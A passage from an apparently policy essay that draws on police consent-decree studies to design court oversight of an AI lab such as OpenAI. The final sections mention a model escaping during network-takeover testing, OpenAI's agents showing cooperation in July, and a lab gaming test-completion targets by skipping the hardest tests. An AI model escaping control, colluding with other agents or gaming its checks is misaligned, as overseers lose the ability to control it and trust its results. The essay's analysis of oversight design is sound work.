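Devi and Fryer have a partial answer. They found no similar rise in crime in cities that had a notorious incident but no investigation. But the Justice Department doesn't choose cities at random. It may investigate where relations between police and residents are worst, and crime might have risen most in those places anyway. Their study gives good reason to worry about an investigation that begins amid public anger, but the estimate of 900 deaths is much less certain than the finding that crime rose after such investigations.

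### What Seattle's officers stopped doing

Seattle's investigation caused little public outrage, so it is a better test of the effect of scrutiny alone. Campbell found that officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative during the investigation. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 or 3%.

The fall in Seattle's stops differs from Devi and Fryer's finding that the amount of policing did not change in investigations without a notorious incident. Crime stayed level, most likely because Seattle's officers gave up the stops that mattered least. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of the total before the investigation but over 90% of the reduction, which implies that officers cut those stops by around 40% and all other stops by only about 5%. Officers have much less room to choose which stops to give up when the total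 falls by 90%, as it did in Chicago.

Arrest reports also grew by 42 words, or 26%, after the investigation. A longer report might help a supervisor spot a bad arrest, or it might only protect the officer who wrote it.

*The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) examined two events that made complaints against officers public. Arrests that led to no conviction fell afterwards, but officers with little recorded misconduct responded more strongly than officers with a lot. Penalties aimed at individual officers seem to work better than public scrutiny. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach found that after Chicago upheld a complaint, the officer concerned committed less misconduct and showed no sign of withdrawing from work, according to the abstract in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*.

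The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), a police union group that opposes the present system of decrees, makes a broader claim about crime. PORAC's *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) compares average crime in the three years before and after decrees in four cities. Violent crime rose in all four, by 7% in Seattle and 34% in Albuquerque. The comparison includes no cities without decrees, and violent crime also rose nationally in 2015 and 2016. Even the Albuquerque figure calls for some caution, because PORAC's press release describes the same 34% as a rise in a single year.

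### Cost and resignations

PORAC says a decree usually costs $3 million to $10 million a year, but its own examples cost more. Chicago spent nearly $700 million in six years, or about $117 million a year. PORAC's *New Orleans, Louisiana* (2025) puts that city's total at about $150 million over 12 years, or about $12.5 million a year. The benefit to Chicago is unclear. *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, Lehman's report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found no appreciable effect on police conduct or public opinion of the department, though the city had not finished carrying out the reforms.

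A frontier lab could afford court-supervised reform at Chicago's yearly cost, which is less than 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Losing staff would be a more serious problem, and the evidence on this from policing is hard to interpret.

More than 300 officers left the New Orleans police in the first two years of its decree. But the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding the Force* reports that the New Orleans and Minneapolis forces are both 40% smaller than they were a decade ago, and Minneapolis has never been under a federal decree. Public hostility can drive officers out even without a decree. *Elevated Police Turnover following the Summer of George Floyd Protests* estimates that voluntary resignations at one large western department rose by 279% after the protests of 2020. Decrees probably add to departures, but none of these studies separates their effect from other causes.

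Departures can also delay the reforms. In 2021 Chicago's monitor warned that vacancies were making it harder for the police to provide the supervision the decree required, according to Police Magazine. The department had complied with only about half of the reforms by then. A lab could have the same problem if a court ordered it to have a second team check every test while the people qualified to join that team were leaving.

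### Oakland's 23 years

Oakland's police came under federal oversight in 2003, after a new officer reported that colleagues were beating people and planting evidence. The department had 16 chiefs in the years that followed, an average of less than 18 months each. New chiefs did not bring quick compliance, and the frequent turnover may have slowed it.

In May 2026 the monitor reported that the department had met all 51 required tasks for the first time. By September it had fallen below the 85% target for finishing serious misconduct investigations on time. Judge William Orrick still ended the oversight on 29 September, saying it was important for the court to "get out of the way", according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers did not object. Oakland's civilian police commission, which voters created in 2016,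 can continue some of the oversight.

Four months is a short time for a reform to last, especially with the judge still supervising. Evidence from other cities is more encouraging but limited. Walker describes evaluations of individual departments as generally favourable, though some departments backslid, and notes that nobody has studied the programme's full effect on even one department.

Formal compliance can also lag behind improvements in policing. Baltimore has fully met only four of the 17 main parts of its decree, yet The Baltimore Banner reports a steep drop in arrests without probable cause.

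### When the government stops enforcing

The federal government's interest in decrees changes with the president. By The Bulwark's count, the Justice Department entered into three decrees with police agencies under George W. Bush and 15 under Barack Obama. In 2018, the first Trump administration restricted their use.

The second Trump administration went further when, on 21 May 2025, the Department of Justice moved to drop its cases against Louisville and Minneapolis, where it had negotiated decrees that judges had not yet approved. It also closed investigations of six other police agencies and retracted its findings that the agencies had violated the Constitution. The department argued that the findings relied on flawed methods and that the decrees would have meant years of "micromanagement" by judges and expensive monitors.

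A judge dismissed the Minneapolis case six days later, as Filter's *Judge Dismisses Federal Consent Decree for Minneapolis Police* reported. Louisville did not oppose dismissal of its case and promised to make most of the changes itself, according to Louisville Public Media (2025). Judge Benjamin Beaton ended that case on 31 December. He accepted that violations had occurred but wrote that elected city leaders should be responsible for reform, WDRB reported.

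Decrees that judges have already approved are harder to abandon. WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements* reported that the Justice Department was reviewing more than a dozen of them but would have to persuade a judge to end each one. The department can still stop pressing for compliance. Its lawyers withdrew from Baltimore's case, and CBS News' *Justice Department terminates some school desegregation cases* reported in October 2026 that the department had supported ending at least 18 school desegregation cases without first asking the court to decide whether the discrimination had stopped.

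Court oversight of Oakland's police lasted through four presidents partly because residents brought the lawsuit and their lawyers stayed on the case. California's suit against OpenAI lacks that protection, since a future attorney general could settle on weak terms or stop enforcing an order. The state could reduce that risk by inviting Delaware to join any settlement, so that either state could enforce it. The judge could also let the monitor report violations directly to the court, without waiting for California to raise them.

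### Useful tests that a lab's staff might avoid

Nobody has measured how scrutiny changes work at an AI lab, so applying the police studies to one requires inference. A safety tester can still face much the same choice as an officer deciding whether to stop a car. A tester might want to find out whether a new model, with its safeguards removed, can take control of a company's network. If the test goes well, the lab fixes a weakness and few outsiders hear about it. But the tester may have to explain the decision in court if the model escapes, so an easier test would be safer for the tester's career.

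An order against OpenAI would follow a notorious incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which makes Chicago a more worrying comparison than Seattle. But testers don't face an angry public in the street, and a lab has its own commercial reasons to know what its models can do. A partial withdrawal like Seattle's therefore seems more likely than a collapse.

Even a pullback like Seattle's could do more harm at a lab. Seattle's officers mostly cut discretionary stops, and those turned out to prevent little serious crime. A lab's discretionary tests, which neither the law nor its published framework requires, include exploratory searches for dangers that nobody has thought to list. If the lab cut those, the mandatory tests would continue, but it might take longer to discover a new kind of failure.

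A judge could watch for this by ordering the lab to log its exploratory tests and the time staff spent on them. Campbell detected the fall in stops because Seattle recorded them. The order could also protect testers who followed the containment rules, whatever happened during the test, and penalize only those who broke them. Rozema and Schanzenbach's results suggest that such specific penalties need not discourage everyone else.

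### Meeting the target and missing the danger

Oakland's 85% target is a reasonable measure, but the police can meet it by putting off the hardest cases. If they have 40 serious cases, they can finish the 34 easiest on time and leave the other six for later. The chief, James Beere, told the judge that many of the late cases in September were complex shootings by officers. Such cases are among those that matter most to the public, but each counts the same toward the target as a simple one.

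A court that told a lab to complete 85% of its planned tests before each launch would create the same incentive. If the lab planned 40 tests, it could skip the six slowest. Those might well be the ones that run large groups of agents for days, which are the most likely to reveal the kind of cooperation that OpenAI's agents showed in July. The order should instead name the tests that the lab can never skip. It could also have outside experts search each model for dangers and count how many the lab's own testers had missed. The lab would find it harder to improve that number by choosing easy work, although it might try to influence who the experts were and how long they had.

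Oakland's police department took 23 years to meet its targets, and no other force could take over the city in that time. A lab's managers would know that a rival might overtake them within months, so they would be more tempted than a police chief to do only what the monitor measured. The monitor should therefore be able to change the measures for each new model, with the judge's approval, before the lab learns how to satisfy them with little effort.
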